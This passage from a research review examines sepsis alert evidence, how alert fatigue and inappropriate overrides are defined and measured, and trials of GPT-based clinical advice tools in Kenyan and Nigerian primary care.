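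A larger follow-up gave weaker results. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (Honeyford, Timney and colleagues, 2025) examined 607,980 patients with serious infections at three NHS trusts, the organisations that run English public hospitals. Two had introduced digital alerts and one a paper screening tool. Mortality was lower afterwards in all three, including the one that used paper. After the researchers adjusted for earlier trends and patient differences, only one trust still had a clear overall fall, with 14% lower odds of death. Patients with stomach bleeding, whom a sepsis alert should not affect, showed no such drop, which is some evidence that a general improvement in care did not cause the fall.

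That trust used the same algorithm as the London network. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* also gives 14% as the reduction in deaths for north-west London, so the trust may well be the same network. If it is, the follow-up does not independently confirm the first result. At a fourth trust, which introduced electronic records but no sepsis tool, the odds of death rose by 27%. The researchers attribute this mainly to changes in how staff recorded diagnoses. If they are right, a change in recording can shift the estimate by more than the effect found for the alert.

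The way sepsis is recorded is an even greater problem for the most favourable study of Epic's first version. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model, but they identified sepsis from billing codes. Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 recorded patients die, and that staff then begin to record 50 milder cases, of whom one dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, although no lives have been saved. Honeyford and colleagues saw this pattern after the introduction of a screening tool. Recorded sepsis increased and a smaller share of the recorded patients died, although the number of deaths rose. They therefore based their main analysis on a broad list of infections.

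Results from other systems are also encouraging but inconclusive. A prospective study at several sites found lower sepsis mortality with TREWS, a Johns Hopkins system that nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* considers their involvement a major reason, but adds that TREWS differs from Epic's model in too many ways to credit any single cause. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which the software automatically called an emergency team. Fewer patients died, and the team had more calls to answer.

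## Alert fatigue: what it is and how it differs from sensible disregard

Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by exposure to too many alerts or to irrelevant ones. Hospitals often attribute a high rate of dismissed alerts to fatigue, but a clinician who dismisses most alerts may be right to do so if most of them are false. To show that a ward has alert fatigue, researchers need evidence that responses got worse and that the alerts are the cause.

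Researchers have rarely measured alert fatigue directly. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched for systematic reviews of alerts to doctors, and expected those on alert fatigue to state how they decided whether it was present. Only one of the 22 reviews they included did so, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. That number measures alert burden, which may cause fatigue but is a different thing. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of the related problem with alarms from monitoring devices, tried to write a common definition and had similar difficulty, because many publications described alarm fatigue loosely or not at all.

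Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences on how clinicians respond. The baseline distinguishes clinicians who have stopped responding from those who never did. The fall must be sustained because a busy flu season can also lower the rate for a few weeks. Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical, and it still needs testing.

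### Why override counts are not enough

Some papers still infer alert fatigue directly from override rates. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, for example, treats high override rates as the behavioural side of alert fatigue. But the rate depends on the mix of alerts as well as on the clinician. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. Removing those alerts could produce this drop even if the pharmacists read the remaining ones no more carefully. If they overrode 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

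Ray and colleagues make a related point using an American study of prescribing alerts for outpatients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) gives the study's figures. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
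|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Dose for patients with weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Switch to a drug on the approved list | 85.0% | 57% | 37% |

Ray and colleagues argue that if doctors had been too fatigued to tell alerts apart, they would have overridden every type at a similar rate. The doctors overrode interaction alerts less often than allergy alerts, but most of their interaction overrides were wrong. This suggests that they read the interaction alerts and misjudged how much they mattered, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. If so, the usual remedy for fatigue, making alerts more specific so that fewer fire, might help less than stating the danger more clearly, and could suppress warnings that patients need.

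The argument is reasonable but not decisive. Kidney-dosing alerts fit it less well, since doctors overrode them often and those overrides were just as rarely appropriate. Doctors may also tire of one type of alert at a time, so unequal override rates don't rule out fatigue. The 12% for interaction alerts is also uncertain. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, over the same three years, and classed 68.2% of them as appropriate. This disagreement about which overrides are mistakes affects any definition of fatigue that depends on appropriate responses.

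### Overload and desensitisation

There are two main explanations of how alerts could wear clinicians down. On the overload account, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss useful alerts among the useless ones. They would then respond worse when a visit produces more alerts, the patient is more complicated or more of the alerts are uninformative. On the desensitisation account, clinicians respond less to alerts they see repeatedly. They would then respond best to a new alert soon after launch and worse as they get used to it, even if the total number of alerts stays the same.

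Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different fixes. If clinicians are overloaded, a hospital should remove uninformative alerts or reduce the workload. If they are desensitised, it would do better to retire old alerts or change how they look.

Ancker and colleagues tried to tell the two apart using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. These included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts for vaccines and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 warnings of drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

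The results for reminders matched part of the overload account. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82) and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year (0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). About a quarter of reminders were such repeats. The amount of work, measured as patients or visits per year, made no difference. Contrary to the overload account, clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect this reflects something unmeasured about those clinicians' patients.

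However, these drops are close to what arithmetic alone would produce. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician acted on the same number of reminders when 4.2 appeared instead of 3.2, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%, which is well within the confidence interval. Similarly, if clinicians ignored every repeat and treated all other reminders as before, five points more repeats would lower acceptance by about 7%. The figures are therefore consistent both with overload and with clinicians responding as well as ever to the reminders that matter. The study acknowledges that nobody reviewed whether the overrides were appropriate. Ignored reminders may also fire again at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause repeats as well as result from them.

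A smaller study that Ancker and colleagues cite gives better evidence of overload. Experts reviewed the charts and identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor linked to these mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. Dilution with useless alerts can't explain that link, because it doesn't turn a right response to an important alert into a wrong one.

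The test of desensitisation was limited because only six reminders, with data from 46 clinicians, were new and common enough to follow from launch. One showed an early peak and then a drop, but it was for flu vaccines, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season. The other five showed no such pattern. An earlier study of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial did find that response rates fell, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to outweigh that finding, and desensitisation may well depend on the alert.

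### Later studies of single alerts

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, avoided the dilution problem by following one alert while the number of other alerts changed. The alert, which did not interrupt physicians' work, appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. The data covered 418 physicians and 55,649 visits at the University of California, Los Angeles, between September 2017 and February 2021.

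During the early rollout, physicians responded to 50–60% of these depression alerts. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate fell over the following months. The decline began before a major software upgrade and before the Covid-19 shutdown. After adjustment for patient and physician differences, physicians who had seen fewer than 125 alerts of any kind (excluding drug warnings) in the previous 90 days responded to an estimated 39.3% of depression alerts. The rate was slightly higher, at 42.0%, for those who had seen 125 to 333 alerts, and fell to 19.8% for those who had seen more than 720.

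Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect, and only on physicians with a moderate number of recent alerts. Physicians with very many recent alerts already responded so seldom that additional ones changed little.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to showing alert fatigue in the sense that Ray and colleagues propose. The study found a long decline from a baseline, and the result held when the analysis removed fixed differences between physicians. Neither overload nor desensitisation explains it neatly. Pure overload should act within the visit, but this decline took months. Desensitisation in its older sense is a dulled response to one particular alert after repeated exposure to it, but here exposure to all sorts of alerts predicted the response to one. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* mentions that fatigue from one type of alert may spread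 to others, which is what the Los Angeles pattern looks like.

The analysis did not adjust for calendar date, so something else that changed in 2019 and 2020 may have contributed. Also, physicians counted as responding only if they clicked one of the options in the alert, so a physician who talked to the patient about depression and started treatment without touching the alert counted as not responding.

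Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, followed a new alert from its first day at a Singapore hospital campus. The alert prompted doctors to check whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, and it reappeared every time a doctor opened the record until somebody ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. It appeared 66,049 times for 1,874 patients, and the 1,152 doctors dismissed it 91.2% of the time. Doctors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on the alert the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

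Wang and colleagues interpret this as habit, an idea that *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) had proposed earlier: the sight of the window triggers the click, with little conscious thought. They gave each doctor a habit score that starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

new score = old score + r × (a − old score)

Here, a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and r sets how fast the habit forms. With r at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row bring the score to 0.65. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

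The score is a weighted average of past dismissals, though, so it will predict the next dismissal whatever the reasons for the earlier ones. A doctor whose patient clearly needs a catheter for three weeks may dismiss the alert thirty times with good reason. The falling response time is also ambiguous, because a doctor who already knows the alert's text doesn't need six seconds to reread it.

### What response logs leave out

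An alert log records a doctor's click and the seconds before it, but not what the doctor was thinking. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025. They found that the doctors used the term "alert fatigue" for at least three different experiences.

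Sometimes the doctors did not notice the alert at all. One described alerts as "part of the furniture". At other times they recognised the alert from its title, colour or layout and closed it without reading the rest. Many thought this efficient and didn't feel fatigued by it, although an alert that looks familiar may contain something new. Drug-allergy and drug-interaction alerts, for instance, could look the same. Doctors did consistently find it tiring to work out how to respond to a wordy or ambiguous alert. Some eventually coped by closing such alerts at once.

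A doctor who dismisses an alert after two seconds may be inattentive or may have judged it quickly and correctly, and one who takes twenty seconds may be thinking carefully or may be confused. Some doctors also found alerts useful even though they nearly always overrode them, because the alerts made them think for a moment, so counting overrides makes these alerts look like failures.

The interviews also point to causes that the software doesn't record. Junior doctors learned to skip alerts by watching colleagues do it. They paid less attention to alerts that went to a whole team, since those were "everyone's job". Pagers, emails, phone calls and WhatsApp messages competed with the alerts on screen. The doctors complained about alerts that were repetitive, irrelevant or bunched together, but seldom about the number of alerts as such, which agrees with Ancker and colleagues.

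Interviews are limited here because people can't report most of the alerts they failed to notice. Newton and colleagues did not compare the doctors' accounts with their logged responses, and they recommend that future studies use both.

### Burden, tiredness and rational discounting

Newton and colleagues treat alert fatigue as a state of mind, while Ray and colleagues would measure it by behaviour. The two approaches can disagree about the same doctor. One who struggles through every alert and resents it, but still responds correctly, carries a heavy alert burden but shows no alert fatigue in the behavioural sense. The behaviour can also persist after the burden falls, as when a hospital halves the number of alerts but staff go on clicking them away out of habit.

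Unlike general tiredness, which affects all of a doctor's work and lifts after rest, alert fatigue is specific to alerts and should still be present on the first morning after a holiday. Several of the Australian doctors said they dismissed more alerts late at night or at the end of a shift, and one said the fatigue "comes in waves when I'm quite busy". The doctors called this alert fatigue, but by the definition used here, these are effects of tiredness or time pressure.

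Rational discounting is harder to separate from alert fatigue. It means giving alerts little attention because experience has shown that they are seldom worth answering, as when the PPV is below the threshold at which responding is worthwhile. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston said of the sepsis flag, "I don’t think I’ve ever caught new sepsis because of it." If that is accurate, ignoring the flag does the clinician's patients very little harm. Another clinician there tolerated false alarms when the danger was serious, which is also consistent with the threshold calculation.

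Clinicians can also disregard alerts unwisely without being fatigued. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to alerts about as often as they are correct. Suppose that 10 of 100 alerts are correct and a nurse, unable to tell which, answers 10 at random. On average she catches one true case, responds to nine false alerts and misses nine true cases. Depending on the stakes, she should answer all the alerts or none.

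One way to tell sensible disregard from fatigue is to improve the alerts and see how quickly clinicians start responding to more of them. Clinicians who had good reason to disregard the old alerts should respond more after the improvement, whereas those who ignored them out of habit or fatigue should take longer to change. The test is imperfect because people who ignore alerts are slow to find out that the alerts have improved.

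### Three wards with the same override rate

Three hypothetical wards each receive 1,000 alerts a month from a tool new to them. After a year, staff on all three override 90% of the alerts. To keep the example simple, they act only on alerts that need action.

| | Cardiology | Surgery | Geriatrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that need action | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Staff act on, first month | 100 (100%) | 270 (90%) | 100 (33%) |
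| Staff act on, after a year | 100 (100%) | 100 (33%) | 100 (33%) |
| Override rate after a year | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In cardiology, staff pick out the alerts that matter and dismiss the rest, as they have from the start. In surgery, the hospital switched on four more alerting tools during the year, and staff now miss two-thirds of the alerts that matter. In geriatrics, staff believe a common drug interaction is harmless and have dismissed warnings about it since the first day.

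Only the surgical ward meets the definition of alert fatigue. Yet a researcher who arrived after a year would find identical figures in surgery and geriatrics, even if experts reviewed every override. The two wards reached those figures in different ways. Surgery probably needs fewer alerts, while geriatrics needs someone to explain the interaction.

The example also shows weaknesses in the definition. If the surgical ward had lost a third of its nurses that year, the fall in responses would show little about alerts unless researchers could account for the staffing. If alerts at previous hospitals had already fatigued the geriatric staff, the first month would be a poor baseline and the definition would miss their fatigue. Old alerts may have no usable baseline. The New York clinics had used their record system since 2003, seven years before the study's data begin, and with fewer than 1%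 of drug warnings accepted, acceptance could hardly fall further.

The results also depend on whether researchers count correct dismissals as appropriate responses. If they do, the surgical ward's score falls only from 97% to 80%, even though the share of necessary actions taken fell from 90% to 33%. The share of necessary actions taken is more revealing, because where one alert in 20 needs action, staff who ignored every alert would score 95% on the broader measure.

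### How much of this applies to machine-learning alerts

Most of the evidence comes from alerts that follow fixed rules, and much of it from drug prescribing. All 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed concern prescribing. The reminders in New York, the depression alert in Los Angeles and the catheter alert in Singapore also followed fixed rules. As far as Newton and colleagues know, none of the Australian doctors used AI-based alerts. One of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined covers machine-learning models for sepsis, but the only alert measure it supplied was the acceptance rate.

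The evidence on machine-learning alerts is mostly interviews and single figures. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed the alert when it contradicted their own assessment, when it interrupted urgent care, when they were not part of the patient's main team, or when staff were already evaluating the patient for sepsis. Apart from the interruptions, these are mostly reasons for sensible disregard, provided the clinicians' own assessments were right. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes the 13% acknowledgement rate for Epic's sepsis alerts to alert fatigue and workflow burden as much as to the model. That may be right, but the rate covers only one year and has no baseline for comparison, so it can't establish the cause.

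The findings on rule-based alerts may not fully apply to AI-based ones. A drug warning names the two drugs, so a doctor can often see why it doesn't apply. A risk score may come without a reason, which probably makes useful alerts harder to pick out and makes it more tempting to dismiss them all. Newton and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that doctors will accept AI-based alerts automatically because so many of them are correct. That is not yet true for sepsis, at least, since most of the updated Epic model's alerts are still false.

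## Overrides: when is ignoring the advice a mistake?

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it or not doing what it advises. Adherence means following the advice, and it can be partial, as when a doctor orders the suggested blood test but keeps the antibiotic that the software advised against. An override is inappropriate if expert reviewers judge it to be wrong for that patient.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician does not follow it |
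|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Patient may benefit | Inappropriate override |
| Advice is wrong | Software leads the clinician into an error | Appropriate override |

An override rate counts overrides of right and wrong advice together, so it can't show how many were mistakes. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 pieces of advice and override 40. In the first, 60 pieces are right and staff follow exactly those, so they make no mistakes. In the second, 90 are right, but staff override 40 of those and follow all ten wrong ones, so they make 50 mistakes.

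Knowing how often the advice is right narrows the possibilities. Where 90 of 100 pieces are right, at most ten overrides can be correct, so at least 30 of the 40 were mistakes:

inappropriate overrides ≥ all overrides − pieces of wrong advice

If only 60 of the recommendations are right, the minimum number of mistaken overrides is zero, so the override rate alone can't show whether clinicians were wrong to ignore any of them. That depends on who decides which recommendations were right, and this is the hardest part to settle.

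### The Penda Health trial

Penda Health runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background and sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The tool then shows a green signal for no concern, yellow for a minor concern or red for a critical one.

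In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with an AI decision support tool (52) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

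Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. These raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, which means 8% higher odds of failure with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which means 23% lower odds.

The two figures can differ because the trial randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups of officers saw their patients in different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, the tool group saw 1,088 patients and the other group saw 401. At Pipeline, they saw 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between the clinics.

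| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Failures are less common with the tool at both clinics but more common overall, because three-quarters of the patients treated with the tool came from the clinic where failures are frequent. This is Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis avoids it by allowing for differences between clinics and between officers. The estimates for 14 of Penda's 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one.

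The adjusted figure is the better of the two, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it makes a large benefit unlikely but can't distinguish a small one from none. A co-author, Bilal Mateen, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

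The notes improved more clearly than the outcomes. In the panel's review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no clear difference in several practices, including correct antibiotic use in patients with fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and the detection of malnutrition in small children.

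### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, rating the advice, how far the officer had followed it, and whether the officer's decision was justified. The panel considered 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of it, and the panel judged 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. The paper's flow diagram gives the counts behind these percentages.

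| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Decisions judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

In 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the officer had followed part of the advice. In 214 the officer had followed none of it, and in the other 15 the officer had followed all of it and the panel thought this was wrong. If an override means following none of the advice, 21.4% of the 1,000 alerts ended in an inappropriate override. If partial adherence also counts, the figure is 70.1%.

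Officers also seem to have been somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. In the table, they followed at least part of 78% of the safe and appropriate advice and 60% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice. But they followed nearly the same share of each in full, at 20% and 21% respectively. Both comparisons are imprecise because only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate.

The panel accepted only 18 of the 232 outright overrides, although it had not rated the advice safe and appropriate in 26 of them. It approved 180 of the 195 cases of full adherence, and the advice was safe and appropriate in exactly 180 of those 195. These may not be the same 180 cases, but the counts suggest that the panel came close to accepting a decision as justified only if it fully followed good advice. If so, an officer with a good reason to do something else would have had little chance of approval.

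Advice can also be appropriate without being needed. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations are seldom wrong but help her only about half the time. She once thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold, until a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whooshing sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Ignoring that alert would have been a serious mistake. A panel could reasonably give the same rating of "appropriate" to a reminder to record another detail of a sore throat, even though ignoring it would usually not harm the patient.

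### Getting the alerts heeded

In February 2024, Penda introduced a first version of AI Consult that gave feedback only if a clinician clicked a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, helped by training and support from colleagues. Some clinicians used it for complex or ambiguous cases and skipped it when they felt confident.

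Clinicians in that study also gave reasons for not following the advice they had asked for. The tool sometimes recommended drugs not available in Kenya or tests that such clinics seldom do, and its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs could differ from the Kenyan protocol. It also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. An override for one of these reasons may well be right even if the advice would be correct in an American hospital. Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, but this doesn't show what they thought of the rest.

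Clinicians using the same version of the tool followed some potentially harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used the tool. They found that 99% of its responses agreed with local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in their notes in 62% of the visits. The physicians also found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 responses, and clinicians followed 67 of these recommendations at least in part.

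Clinicians followed harmful advice in 58% of the cases where it occurred, but changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall. This may be because nearly half of the harmful responses recommended an unsuitable medicine, and adding a drug to a plan is easier than taking a better history. Follow-up reviews found that no patient came to harm. Still, a hospital that only pushes its staff to follow more advice risks replacing inappropriate overrides with errors caused by following bad advice.

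The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which visits had used the tool rated a sample of the notes. In the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors.

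Penda achieved this only after a poor start. It tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of at least one part of the visit was red. The tool also ran silently for officers who could not see its output, so Penda knew how many visits would have ended in red without alerts. Comparing the two groups is a much better measure than a plain adherence rate, which includes things the clinician would have done anyway. At the beginning, 35–40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little.

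Penda's staff then watched officers at work and found that the system was often too slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers wrote up visits only after patients had gone to collect their medicines, when it was too late to change the prescription, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. A respected colleague at each clinic promoted the tool. Managers also told officers how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against others, which surprised many of them. By the end, the share of visits left in red had fallen to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

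Diagnostic errors seem to have followed the same course. In the first month, before the coaching and the rankings, the reduction in errors was only 6.4%, which could have been due to chance. But the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the tool improved in the meantime, so the coaching may explain only part of the difference. Some officers may also have learned to write notes that passed the model's checks without changing the care they gave. Patients reported no clear difference in how they felt. Among those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better (p = 0.23). Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients for these calls. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

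The ratings allow a rough check on whether visits left in red contained mistakes. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the tool's last check of the diagnosis was red, compared with 35.3% for yellow and 20.5% for green, so the colours are clearly informative. Yet the rater saw no serious diagnostic error in more than half of these red visits, whereas the panel in the later trial judged 92% of outright overrides to be wrong.

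Part of the gap probably arises because the two groups of raters were asked different questions. Korom and colleagues had raters assess the diagnosis without telling them that there was an alert, while the trial's panel read the advice, mostly approved of it, and then assessed the clinician's response to it. The earlier raters also disagreed a good deal about whether a diagnosis contained an error, with a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

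Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to heed the alerts in the trial because they wanted to see the tool's effect under routine conditions. More coaching might have produced a clearer benefit. The earlier study makes it plausible that more coaching would have reduced errors in the notes, but it gives no good evidence that patients would have done better.

### A Nigerian study with a physician in the next room

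Panels that read notes can judge only what somebody wrote down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this limitation at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who drafted a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans did not affect the patient's care.

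The health workers took the feedback seriously, changing the prescriptions in 54% of their plans and the diagnoses in 41%. After 95% of visits, they said it had helped them provide better care. The feedback contained nearly four suggested changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether each one would bring the plan closer to the physician's and whether the health workers had followed it. The results per 100 patients were as follows:

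| Effect of the suggested change | Followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 74 | 124 | 198 |
| Further from the physician's plan | 44 | 88 | 132 |
| Unclear | 9 | 37 | 45 |

When suggestions are judged against the physician's plan, health workers followed 37% of the helpful ones and 34% of the unhelpful ones. Following every suggestion would have produced 66 more helpful changes than unhelpful ones (198 − 132). Following about a third at random would have produced a surplus of 22. The health workers achieved a surplus of 30, and following only the helpful suggestions would have produced 198.

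The health workers were more discerning than these totals make them look. They followed 52% of the helpful suggestions about prescriptions and 35% of the unhelpful ones. For general advice to the patient, the figures were 34% and 11%. They did little better than chance with laboratory tests (48% and 45%). The overall difference is small largely because more than a third of the helpful suggestions concerned the patient's history or examination, and health workers rarely acted on suggestions of that kind, helpful or not.

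The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were better by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans lacking a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians thought useless.

Laboratory results support the physicians on that last point. The research team offered tests for anaemia, malaria and urinary infection to patients with suitable symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the feedback, health workers added 27 anaemia tests, of which one (about 4%) was positive, compared with an anaemia rate of 11% among the patients whom the study could classify. The feedback did reduce the number of negative malaria tests. In one case, though, the LLM told the health worker to make sure that the malaria test was positive before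 treating, and the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The test would have been positive, so this response is hard to classify in a two-by-two table.

### Whose judgment, and from what information

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the original and revised plans for 59 of the patients to academic physicians, who had the notes and test results but never met the patients. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 93% of the same original plans, and the rate fell by only about four points after revision, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups judged identical plans, but the percentages don't describe ordinary visits because the team had picked patients with serious or much-changed ratings. The two groups agreed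 on whether a plan risked short-term harm barely more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.06 or less).

Much of the disagreement seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the LLM often urged health workers to address. The academic reviewers saw a large benefit in this, presumably because treatment can prevent a stroke years later. The physicians on site may have known less about long-term risks, or known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The clinic's instructions to the LLM described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. So a health worker who ignored the LLM's advice about blood pressure was doing roughly what the clinic wanted, even though the academic reviewers considered the override inappropriate.

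The LLM bases its advice on the health worker's note, so the advice can't take into account a symptom the health worker never asked about. A reviewer who reads the same note can't notice the omission, and the advice will look sensible. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the LLM the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's and generating the feedback again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, with about ten more helpful ones and seven fewer unhelpful ones per 100 patients. Its prescription suggestions showed no clear change, and overall the LLM still made more than one unhelpful suggestion per patient. Missing information can explain only a small part of the disagreement, unless the physicians' notes left out just as much.

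The physicians who saw the patients are an imperfect standard too. Of the 49 patients with abnormal anaemia tests, they had ordered a test for four, so some of the advice that moved a plan "further from the physician" could have been correct. They also rated plans against one they had written themselves, which reflected their habits as well as what they learned from seeing the patient. A trial's choice of standard can therefore determine whether a tool appears to work.

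In the Penda trial, too, reviewers of notes saw clear improvement, but patient outcomes did not clearly change. The reviewers may have overrated the advice, in which case many of the 716 "unjustified" decisions were harmless or even right. Or the advice may have been good, but most patients in primary care recover within 14 days whatever anyone does, so even a real mistake rarely shows up as a treatment failure. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. It gives good evidence that officers didn't use a lot of sound, guideline-based advice, but much weaker evidence that their patients were worse off as a result.

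In some cases, almost any judge would agree that ignoring the advice would be a mistake. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending that the officer reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The child later died. Korom and colleagues think the advice would likely have prevented or reduced the harm if the officer had seen and followed it. But at that time red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda did not yet record whether officers acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the officer overrode the advice or never saw it.

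## Time pressure and workload

Slow responses were one of the first problems with Penda's tool. Lack of time can affect clinicians' use of advice in other ways too, and "busy" can mean at least three things.

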